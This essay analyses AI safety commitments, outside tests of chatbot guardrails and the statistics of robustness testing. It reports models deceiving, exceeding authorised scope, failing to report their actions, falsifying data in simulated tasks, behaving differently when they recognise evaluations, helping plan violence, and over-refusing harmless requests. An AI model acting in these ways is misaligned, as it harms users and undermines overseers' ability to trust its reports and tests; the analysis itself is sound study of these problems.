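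OpenAI had added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed and checking that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The same update removed persuasion, including the use of AI for political influence, from the framework. OpenAI now handles it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may work well, but they include no capability threshold at which OpenAI must hold back a model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on the practices that California and the European Union now expect of it. The Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go further than the law,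 and the company can change those most freely.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents. Both companies still allow themselves to proceed when a rival does, but neither has announced a plan to release a model it has found unsafe.

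### When OpenAI held a model back

In 2026 OpenAI also delayed its own work several times for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later said it had stopped some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had held back larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main run on 28 August under new safety requirements. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

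The clearest case came a month later, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In the company's alignment tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions.

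OpenAI shelved Astra 6.1, a flagship product, because of a test result, which is good evidence against the view that voluntary testing is only for show. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) described the model as intended for both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The timing was also bad for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic.

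Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company was making it. OpenAI wrote the tests, chose the standard for passing and could have set it lower. The standard was also at least partly relative, since OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra stayed on the market, although the British AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Without knowing how OpenAI sets the standard, outsiders can't predict whether the company would stop the next model with similar results.

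The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed also concerned how it carries out tasks, not whether it refuses dangerous requests or how it treats a person in despair. OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to shelve an erotic mode for ChatGPT, after staff and advisers objected, is a closer parallel for content guardrails. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) linked that decision partly to errors in checking users' ages.

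### The race as a game

OpenAI's restraint is surprising if you accept the usual argument about competition. Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law on the most capable models, makes that argument in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He describes a company that spends six months on safety testing while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses market share, so it cuts its next round of testing to three months, and later rounds to two and then one.

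A simple game shows why this could happen even if both companies want to be careful. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to test a new model properly or skip the tests. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers mean a company does better.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 11 |
| **A skips** | A gets 11, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

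If B tests, A gets 8 by testing and 11 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 7 each, although they would have gotten 8 each if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the law imposes a penalty worth 4 on any company that skips testing, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If its rival tests, a company that skips gets 11 − 4 = 7, less than the 8 from testing. If its rival also skips, it gets 7 − 4 = 3, less than the 5 from testing alone. Both companies therefore test, and nobody pays the penalty. Each gets 8 instead of the 7 it got without the law, which may be why some companies ask for regulation that binds their competitors too.

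To deter skipping, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 3, the gain from skipping while the other company tests. If the regulator catches only half of those who skip, a penalty of 4 averages out to 2, and a company again does better by skipping alone (9) than by testing (8).

Customers could have the same effect without any law. If a company that skips its tests loses customers worth 4, its payoffs fall to the same 7 and 3, and it does better to test. But customers have to know who skipped, care about it, and have a safer company to switch to. If both companies skip, A's unhappy customers have no safety reason to prefer B, and the loss may disappear. If it does, each company gets 7 by skipping and only 5 by testing alone, so two companies that have started skipping will continue. A legal penalty avoids this problem because it applies to both at once.

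There is some evidence on what customers reward. All 16 companies in the Wang study published information about what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces, but only two showed that they had red-teamed every named risk. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI in September were complaining about the delay. Business customers may well be more cautious than those users, but they too would need test results they could compare.

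The table covers a single round, but companies compete repeatedly. If A skips testing and B responds by skipping from then on, A gains 3 in the first round but loses 1 in each later round, getting 7 instead of 8, so three later rounds cancel the gain. Two companies that expect to compete for years could therefore keep each other testing without a regulator. The clauses about rivals in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies can be read as promises to be careful for as long as the other is. But each company has to be able to see what the other does, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

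It is unclear how closely the real industry resembles the simple game. Bores wrote that companies were already shortening their safety tests. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its tests considerably since GPT-4, and the company's reply that automation had helped it find "a good balance". Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, so this is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on at full speed. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, and in the simple game OpenAI should have carried on.

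The most likely explanation is that skipping tests is sometimes worth less than 11. A model that deceives its users or breaks into other companies' systems can cost its maker money, and some of the people who run these companies fear the technology themselves. These costs are large for a model that hacks outside systems in public view, but may be small for one that gives a few more bad answers to people in crisis, whom the company may never hear from. Companies probably have a stronger incentive to skip tests for these less visible failures.

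### Companies that promise nothing

The game has only two players, and both can be bound. In the real market, a company can avoid breaking promises by making none. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a safety framework, so a record of which promises companies kept would show no breaches by either.

Such companies can weaken other companies' promises. Suppose a third company skips its tests and takes customers worth 2 from each of the two that test. Those two now get 6 each, less than the 7 they had when both skipped. If skipping would win the customers back, the two would do better if they both stopped testing. This is close to the worry that Anthropic gave as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. Even if the two keep testing, the customers who left are now using an untested chatbot, so the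 public gains less than one would expect from the number of companies that test.

The users who complained about GPT-6.1 Astra threatened to move to Anthropic, which ranked first in the safety index, so their threats don't show that people leave careful companies for careless ones. A law could also cover companies that never signed a voluntary commitment, provided they do business where it applies and someone enforces it. Mistral, which ranked last in the index, is based in the European Union, which the institute itself calls a leader in AI safety regulation.

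## Whether guardrails hold in use

A company can release the safeguards it promised and still fail to protect its users. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. It released parental alerts and break reminders, though some features arrived weeks after the announcement. OpenAI would get credit for those releases on a scorecard of kept promises, but someone has to use the chatbot as a teenager would to learn whether the protections work.

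### A before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after the new protections launched. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* in October 2026. Testers ran a large set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. They ran the same prompts on accounts with the new protections between 25 August and 28 September, bringing the total to more than 4,000. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

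Much of that rating rests on how ChatGPT treated users in crisis. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers posing as 13-year-olds then checked each reply:

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
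| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If any of the three resources counts as a pass, the failure rate rose slightly after the launch, from 23% to 26%. Some individual topics shifted much more. On depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both rounds, but the share with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The institute expects at least 95% on the most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

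These failures were mostly omissions. ChatGPT generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. Clinicians judged much of its advice sound. But its replies had become less urgent, and it had almost stopped asking questions such as whether the user was in immediate danger. It also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the psychiatrists thought none of the 30 called for one.

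The guardrail against violent roleplay was weaker. In one scene ChatGPT said it would not play the part, then played it in the next sentence, so the reply would have passed a test that simply counted refusals.

The comparison can't prove that the teen mode caused any of these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed. It also scored every reply separately, so a chatbot that gave a hotline early in a conversation and did not repeat it could lose marks. The institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it gets some of its money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though it keeps control over what it publishes.

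### The dispute over parental alerts

When ChatGPT detects signs of a crisis, it can alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks produced two alerts each. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

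OpenAI replied that parents can receive alerts only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute found that some of its test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. But the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can separate the two explanations, and the institute did not say how many there were. In either case, a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried will get no warning for the first few hours. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page after the institute's test.

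Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a success rate, although Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the parent alerts look almost useless. Only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and a parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per message. Both alerts came within an hour of the testing on those topics. A better criticism is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more followed as the conversations continued. OpenAI disputed the wider findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

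The safeguards also have to reach the minors they are meant for. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and is supposed to move suspected minors into the teen version. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

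### Simulated children and simulated attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, has repeatedly tested ChatGPT with fictional teenage users. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reports that in the latest test, the researchers judged 41% of replies harmful. The share rose to 82% when they used simple techniques to get around the guardrails. ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old and did not notify the parents in almost every crisis.

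CCDH's earlier results were similar. In August 2025 it classed 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful (Education Week, 2025). According to MarketBeat, OpenAI said it was working to improve how ChatGPT identifies distress but did not directly address the findings. Two months later, CCDH compared GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, with its predecessor. It classed 53% of GPT-5's replies as harmful, compared with 43% of the older model's, according to CCDH slides hosted by Better Internet for Kids (2026).

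That comparison is awkward for OpenAI because GPT-5 introduced safe completion in place of flat refusals. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that CCDH argued the new method was less effective than refusal and urged European regulators to step in. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since a strict grader could mark the general answers that safe completion allows as harmful. The fall from 53% in 2025 to 41% in 2026 is weak evidence of progress unless the group used the same prompts and standard each time.

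CCDH and the Youth AI Safety Institute both found the parental alerts unreliable. But the institute found in August and September 2026 that ChatGPT generally withheld methods of self-harm, while CCDH reported in November that ChatGPT recommended some. Both results could be accurate, because the two groups used different prompts and different definitions of a bad answer, and OpenAI may have changed the product in between. A law that set a maximum failure rate would need its own definition of a bad answer, and whether a chatbot passed could depend on which definition was used.

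CCDH and CNN also tested ten chatbots for help with violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Perplexity and Meta AI assisted in virtually every exchange, and puts the total at more than 700 replies.

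Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* fairly called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, since 18 scenarios can't represent every violent request. But the small sample doesn't easily explain why one chatbot nearly always helped and another mostly refused in the same scenarios. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it had strong protections and "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". If the fix worked, an outside test did some good without any law, although the researchers found the problem only after the public had been using the chatbot for some time.

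Users can also report bad answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried this with OpenAI and received no response to 19 of its 20 reports (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The company may have read them and acted without replying, but the person who reported a problem could not know whether it had.

### A better result on disinformation

Chatbots did better in a test of foreign propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In Huo (2026), *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

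The summaries' poor results suggest that protection depends on the product built around a model, not only on the kind of technology. The test measured what happens when people ask about a false story, not whether a chatbot would write propaganda for someone who wanted to spread it. That second case is harder for a guardrail, and a rule against misuse would have to cover it.

### Long conversations and the death of Adam Raine

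Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old, died in April 2025. DIGIT reported that his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. That August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

OpenAI's admission matters for testing, however a court decides the Raine case, because many tests use a single message or a short series. Even the institute's hour-long conversations are brief compared with months of daily use. Other evidence also points to a problem with sustained pressure. Researchers at Lancaster University found that ChatGPT could mirror and escalate insults and threats when a user stayed hostile, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026).

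Later in 2025, OpenAI said it had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could safely relax restrictions in most cases. Guardrails therefore change deliberately as well as by accident, and a product may have different rules a few months after it is tested.

Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits in California, filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no history of mental illness. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups behind the suits, alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing. If this is true, a duty to test before release would have covered that conduct, but the tests might still have missed the problem, particularly if it appeared only after weeks of conversation.

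### What the states allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Uthmeier also opened a criminal investigation, based on messages between ChatGPT and the suspect in a deadly shooting at Florida State University. According to Radio Royal, OpenAI responded that it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and notifies the police of imminent and credible threats.

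Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states want courts to order stronger protections and impose penalties. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted industry-wide policies.

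Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit for at least $2.035 billion. Its lawyers allege that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass, that parents received no alerts about risky conversations, and that OpenAI often fails to confirm parental consent. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) also reported that Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit and cited cases across the country.

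OpenAI can contest all of these claims in court. The claims are also not fully independent of the tests. Duncan (2026) writes in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* that the Oregon Department of Justice relied partly on "multiple studies", and CCDH says its research is helping the state's case. Treating the studies and the lawsuit as separate evidence may therefore count some of the same conversations twice. A lawsuit can add internal documents if the court makes the company produce them.

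### Images made with Grok

In January 2026, California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of real women and minors without their consent, CyberMaterial reported. European regulators also opened investigations into sexualised material from Grok, including fake nudes, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued over images of children.

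Common Sense Media tested Grok with teenagers' accounts from November 2025 to 22 January 2026 and judged it unsafe for teens, citing weak guardrails, poor identification of users under 18, and frequent sexual and violent material (Common Sense Media, 2026). TechCrunch reported in *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* that paying subscribers could still edit photographs of real people to remove their clothing at that time.

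xAI had launched the image generator in August 2025 with a "spicy mode" for sexual content, so the company meant to permit a good deal that its competitors refuse, and such a product could pass tests that xAI set for itself. The people in the photographs had no say in the matter. A parent who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can at least take it away from their child, but a woman whose picture a stranger has altered may never have used Grok, and she can't protect herself by choosing a safer chatbot.

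### Where guardrails have improved

Outside testers have found progress, mostly on the dangers easiest to recognise. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved but still rated the chatbot "High Risk". A month later, its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. They remained poor at recognising other conditions, which Common Sense Media estimated affect 20% of young people.

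The 2026 results are similarly mixed, with gains on substance use and losses on depression. The earlier and later ratings can't be read as a trend, because the institute has since added harder tests.

Safeguards against deliberate misuse have also improved. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that expert testers took much longer to defeat the best safeguards than earlier ones, though all could still be defeated.

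Specialised products suggest that companies could do more. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. They found one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk, but also identified a safer design. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that when testers explicitly disclosed a crisis to apps made for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users in far more countries, so it may not be able to copy that service exactly, but the example makes it harder to argue that hours of delay are unavoidable.

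### From a failure rate to harm

CCDH's 41% does not mean that ChatGPT harms 41% of the children who use it. Testers choose conversations in which a bad answer is possible, and most homework questions are not like that. The number of people harmed in a week depends on four things:

users × share who have a risky conversation × failure rate in those conversations × chance that a failure causes harm

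Tests estimate only the third factor, and only for the testers' own prompts. Chatbots could do better in real conversations, because few teenagers set out to find their weak points, or worse, because real conversations can be longer and more ambiguous. The last factor is less than one, since a reply without a hotline number may still persuade someone to tell their mother. This factor also excludes harm that would have happened anyway.

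OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 of them, or a million people, has a conversation in a given week that calls for a crisis referral. At the 26% failure rate from the institute's test, 260,000 of them would get no referral. At a 1% failure rate, which would easily pass the institute's 95% standard, 10,000 still wouldn't get one. If one in 1,000 of these failures seriously harmed someone, that would be 260 people a week in the first case and 10 in the second.

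A regulator considering a mandate can tell which of two guardrails is better without knowing how many users are in danger or how often a bad answer leads to harm. As long as the test resembles real use, halving the failure rate halves the harm whatever those numbers are. But the regulator needs both numbers to judge whether the reduction is worth its cost.

Lawsuits can't show how often guardrails fail. With a billion users, some people will die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if it never gives a bad answer, and someone a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. The best evidence on how often risky conversations occur is in the companies' own records. The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI to share data with independent researchers and give them access to its products before release.

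## What a robustness test can and cannot show

Even a crude test can detect a gap as large as the one between Claude and Perplexity on requests about violence. But a regulator may need to know that a guardrail almost never fails, or that one company's 1% failure rate is really better than another's 2%. Whether a test can show either depends partly on its sample size and partly on how closely it resembles what users do.

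### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 3,000 requests that it should refuse, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would still be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. That chance would be smaller at any higher failure rate, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tries with no failures is about 3/n. Thirty clean tries therefore only put the rate below about 10%, while showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. A computer can easily send 300,000 requests, but psychiatrists can't read that many replies, so large tests have to rely on AI graders.

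Comparing two guardrails also takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, a tester needs roughly 2,300 tries on each. The Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that missed crisis referrals rose from 23% to 26% rests on 201 prompts. If we treat the replies as independent, the margin of error on that change is about 8 percentage points, though it may be smaller because the institute used the same prompts both times. The rise is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT got worse overall. The fall in hotline referrals on depression, from 63% to 3%, is much too large to be due to chance.

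These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of tries in advance and reports every run. A guardrail that fails once in 1,000 tries has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tries without a failure. But if the company runs the whole test ten times and publishes only the best run, the chance that the published run has no failures rises to 40%. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI experts wondered whether OpenAI had raised the scores of its model GPT-6 Astra by re-running evaluations under different conditions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford also complained that OpenAI's documentation of one internal test, on factual errors, did not include the number of test items, which outsiders need to calculate a margin of error.

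### Why hostile users break the assumptions

The rule of three works if the tries are independent and randomly sampled from the requests the chatbot will receive. A good sample of real conversations with ordinary users comes close to meeting these conditions. But someone trying to defeat a guardrail does not choose requests at random, and can keep going after a refusal.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 392 tries it is 98% (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the source of that second figure, identifies a published study that overlooked this effect. The study concluded that one attack method was more effective than another because it succeeded on 89% of requests rather than 31%, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one.

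The researchers also ran their own test on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. With 50 tries per request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each. The two studies used different graders, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. But if a law set a maximum failure rate without specifying the number of tries, the same model could pass or fail depending on how many were used.

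Even the 63% figure is right only if every try has the same chance of getting past the guardrail. An average failure rate of 1% could also mean that the guardrail always fails on one request in 100 and never fails on the others. Repeating the same request would be pointless, but a person who varied their requests would eventually find the one that works. They could then reuse it and tell other people about it. The failure rate for all of them would be close to 100%, although the average in the company's test would still be 1%.

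A better measure for hostile use is how many attempts a guardrail can withstand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes such a test. Automated attackers hold a conversation with the model, adjust to its answers and make a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that surround the released product, so a real attacker would face further obstacles. But people may try approaches that the automated attackers do not.

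### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

A grader can miss bad answers and can also flag good ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for how these errors affect a result, which in words is:

reported failure rate = (share of bad answers caught × true failure rate) + (share of good answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true failure rate))

In their example, two chatbots both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each chatbot's replies correctly. But the grader reports a failure rate of 60% for one chatbot and 46% for the other if it catches 90% of the first chatbot's bad answers and wrongly flags 30% of its good ones, but catches 76% of the second chatbot's bad answers and wrongly flags 16% of its good ones. A regulator would conclude that the second chatbot was safer, when only the grading differed. The researchers recommend publishing the grader's error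 rates separately for each system.

Grading errors matter even more when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times too high. A grader that misses half of all bad answers makes the reported rate too low. If that grader finds no failures in 3,000 tries, the tester can claim only that the true rate is below 0.2%.

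Tests also differ in how they score a partial refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives different scoring rules for two sets of test questions, SorryBench and AgentHarm. On SorryBench, partial help counts as help, even if the reply contains disclaimers. On AgentHarm, a whole run counts as a refusal if any message in it is a refusal. ChatGPT's reply in the violent roleplay, where it declined the part and then played it, could fail under the SorryBench rule and pass under the AgentHarm rule.

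Some test questions are poor measures of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful questions from a published study and found that many were innocuous, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A company could improve its score on that set by refusing questions it should answer.

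### The cost of refusing too much

A useful robustness test must also measure over-refusal, because a chatbot that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero. Harmful requests are rare, so over-refusal is a bigger problem than a filter's accuracy might suggest.

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

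| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

About 91% of the requests the filter blocks (999 of 1,098) are harmless. If the company cut the share of harmless requests it blocks to 0.1%, about half of the blocked requests would still be harmless. If a billion users each made one request, the original filter would block about 10 million harmless requests.

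Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. A biology student who can't get an answer about a pathogen loses some time, and most people would accept that to prevent an attack. It is harder to justify turning away someone who wants to know how to help a suicidal friend.

A company can improve the balance by being stricter only where harmful requests are more common. If 1 request in 10 is harmful, only about 8% of what the same filter blocks is harmless. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The company also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. If a law required companies to publish only how safely their chatbots handle harmful requests, they could satisfy it by making the chatbots less useful.

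### Training for the test

Developers who know a test's prompts in advance can train a model to pass it without making the model safer in general. OpenAI tried to guard against this in its fixed set of hostile prompts for Astra by taking half of them from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A good score on that half is better evidence that the model has become safer in general.

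The comparison with older models is less informative, because OpenAI designed these prompts to defeat earlier models and warned readers to expect lower scores from them. If a teacher collects the questions one student got wrong and gives them to an equally good student, the second student will probably do better. A new model can look improved for the same reason.

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company whose products performed well only in tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The tests followed a set driving pattern, which made them easy to recognise. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software. Researchers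 at West Virginia University had discovered the excess emissions by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

An AI company could cheat as Volkswagen did, for example by using a stricter filter on an evaluator's account. A chatbot could also behave differently in tests without the developer intending it, and perhaps without the developer knowing. During training, a model may learn to recognise the artificial style of a test and answer more carefully.

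### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest of the reasoning settings Apollo reported, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting.

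In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model recognised the tests so often. The same doubt applies to any refusal test that a model can recognise, although falsifying data is not itself a failure of a content guardrail.

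The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), summarising OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thought it safe to assume that future Astra models would always recognise tests unless OpenAI changed course. Two models are weak evidence for such a strong prediction, but the increase is worrying.

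Whether a model recognises a test matters only if doing so changes its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on this. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that several open-weight models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark.

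Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in another Chinese model, QwQ-32B. They identified the neurons (single units of the network) whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was in a test, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level. The remarks about tests almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in runs where the model had not mentioned a test, and the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal. A tester who suppresses a model's awareness of being tested to get a more accurate result may therefore weaken the guardrail they are trying to measure.

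Awareness can also make a guardrail look worse than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between runs in which a model suspects a test of its ability to follow instructions and runs in which it suspects a test of its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first kind of run. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise warns that safety audits can overestimate or underestimate how readily a model refuses, so subtracting a few points from every score would not correct for awareness.

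The road test that exposed Volkswagen has a rough equivalent for chatbots. Testers can use ordinary accounts without warning the company, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, though a model might still detect that a conversation is artificial. Companies could avoid this problem by having people check a random sample of real conversations, with names and other personal details removed. But these checks would still intrude on users' privacy, and the sample would contain few attempts to build weapons.

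### Results that go out of date

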